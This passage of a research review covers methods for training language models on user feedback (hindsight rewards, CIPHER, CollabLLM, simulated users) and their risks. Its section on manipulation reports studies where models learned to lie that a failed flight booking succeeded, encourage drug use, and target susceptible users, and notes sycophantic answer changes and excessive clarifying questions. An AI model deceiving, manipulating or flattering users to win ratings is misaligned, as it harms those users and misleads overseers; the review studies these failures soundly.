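$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

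where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.1 once the model has seen the objection. Its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8, so training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities would hardly have moved and the model would have learned almost nothing.

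The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, so the method works on noisy data, though better on selected conversations.

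A more serious weakness is that the model may change its answer when the user is wrong, as Claude 1.3 did in Sharma and colleagues' tests. If a model gives way this easily, an unjustified objection would make the correct answer less likely in hindsight, and the method would then train the model not to give that answer in the first place. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards bad behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, but don't test this.

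### Preferences inferred from edits

A tool can also adapt to one person without retraining its model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CIPHER. When a user substantially edits the tool's draft, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read the description and correct it.

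The researchers tested CIPHER on summarizing and email writing, using 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the type of document, wanting news retold for young children, for example, and Wikipedia articles as bullet points. CIPHER cut total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have cut it by 86% and 94%. Methods that inferred one preference for all types of document did worse on summaries than an assistant that learned nothing.

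The evidence from people is limited. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 11 of them. The simulated user edited only for reasons the researchers had specified, whereas a real writer may edit for other reasons, such as cutting a paragraph because the meeting it describes was cancelled.

### Rewards for effects on later turns

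Standard RLHF gives a clarifying question little credit, because its benefit comes in a later answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a response for its effect on the rest of the conversation. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the response and $f$ a possible continuation, the reward is

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f)\right]$$

$R$ scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracting a penalty for length. Because collecting several real continuations of every response is impractical, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. The researchers found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

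In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. The original Llama-3.1-8B writes code straight away, assuming the user wants everything in lowercase with common words removed. The trained model asks about such choices first. A judge that sees only the immediate responses rates the code higher, but the questions, which lead to a correct program, get the higher reward for later turns.

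The researchers then had 201 Mechanical Turk workers each write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and finished 10.4% faster. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant had been instructed, but not trained, to ask questions. One user complained that this assistant kept repeating its questions. The results are good evidence that training can improve a writing tool, but the study covered only single sessions, and participants rated the quality of their own documents.

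CollabLLM also sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for the original Llama, though it also did so on more of the ambiguous ones (53% compared with 16%). Some users in the writing study complained that it made them repeat information.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, train an assistant to ask fewer and better questions. They start with a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details and write a short request from the rest. A simulated user has the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about, and sometimes runs out of patience. The assistant is rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovers, weighted by importance. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained assistant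 helped users match reference images significantly better while asking significantly fewer questions. However, the participants had a target image in front of them, whereas many writers find out what they want only as they write.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Much of this training uses language models to simulate users, so flaws in the simulation can carry over to the assistant. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with human customers on the same tasks. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators gave more information at the start and complained less when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

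Simulators' ratings of the experience were also a poor guide to people's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while comparing separate groups of people gave a score of 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

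Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. In their study of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A tool tuned on simulators could therefore serve these users less well without anyone noticing.

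Training simulators on real conversations makes their messages more like those of real users. Naous and colleagues, at Google and Georgia Tech, trained Gemma models to produce a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before writing the user's next message. On a measure of how closely the text resembles real users' writing, where 1 is a perfect match, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.85, compared with 0.51 for a prompted model of the same size. Using its ratings as the reward produced competitive assistants with less than half the compute of a separate judge. However, Gemini had inferred the reactions and ratings in the training data from the conversations, so the simulator learned one model's estimates of what users were thinking.

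In the studies of CollabLLM and image requests, people preferred assistants trained with simulators or used them more successfully, but simulators aren't good enough to replace those human tests.

### Models that learn to manipulate susceptible users

A reward based on users' ratings may have contributed to flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported worse behaviour in simulations. Its experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

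In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. A simple calculation shows why feedback from the majority doesn't prevent this. Suppose susceptible users give harmful advice +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, while giving harmful advice only to the susceptible 2% earns 1. The gain is small, but nothing in the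 reward favours good advice for susceptible users if the model can recognise them.

Users are easier for a model to target than hired raters, because they reveal a great deal about themselves, while the model usually has no information about the raters. Methods that summarise users' history for the model give it the information it needs to target them.

To reduce harm, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they never showed one when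 only 2% of users were susceptible. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments show what such a reward can teach, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, language models played all the users, and the descriptions of the susceptible users usually hinted that they were gullible. A general benchmark may never trigger the behaviour, so it is worth inspecting conversations from the same kinds of users who supplied the feedback.

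Rewarding later effects helps only if the later measurement captures a benefit, such as working code, rather than more approval. Williams and colleagues included a setting in which a user who followed harmful advice enjoyed the result at first and then rated the assistant more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. CollabLLM looks only two turns ahead, and even Composer's check on surviving edits can't show whether a programmer has become too dependent on the tool to spot its mistakes.

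### Privacy and consent

Training on edits and conversations requires storing what people wrote, which may include confidential code or personal problems. For the CollabLLM study, Wu and colleagues asked workers to agree to publication, told them to leave out personal information, scanned the text for it and planned a manual review. These steps are feasible for 201 paid participants but not for a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

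Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and proper governance, but their method doesn't provide any of these. Consent is also harder to get for inferences than for text, because someone who agrees to share a conversation may not expect a company to derive a profile of their tastes from it, as Jin and colleagues' method does. CIPHER stores the preferences it infers in plain words that the user can inspect, and a company could let users delete them. Once a company has trained a shared model on someone's conversations, removing their influence is much harder.
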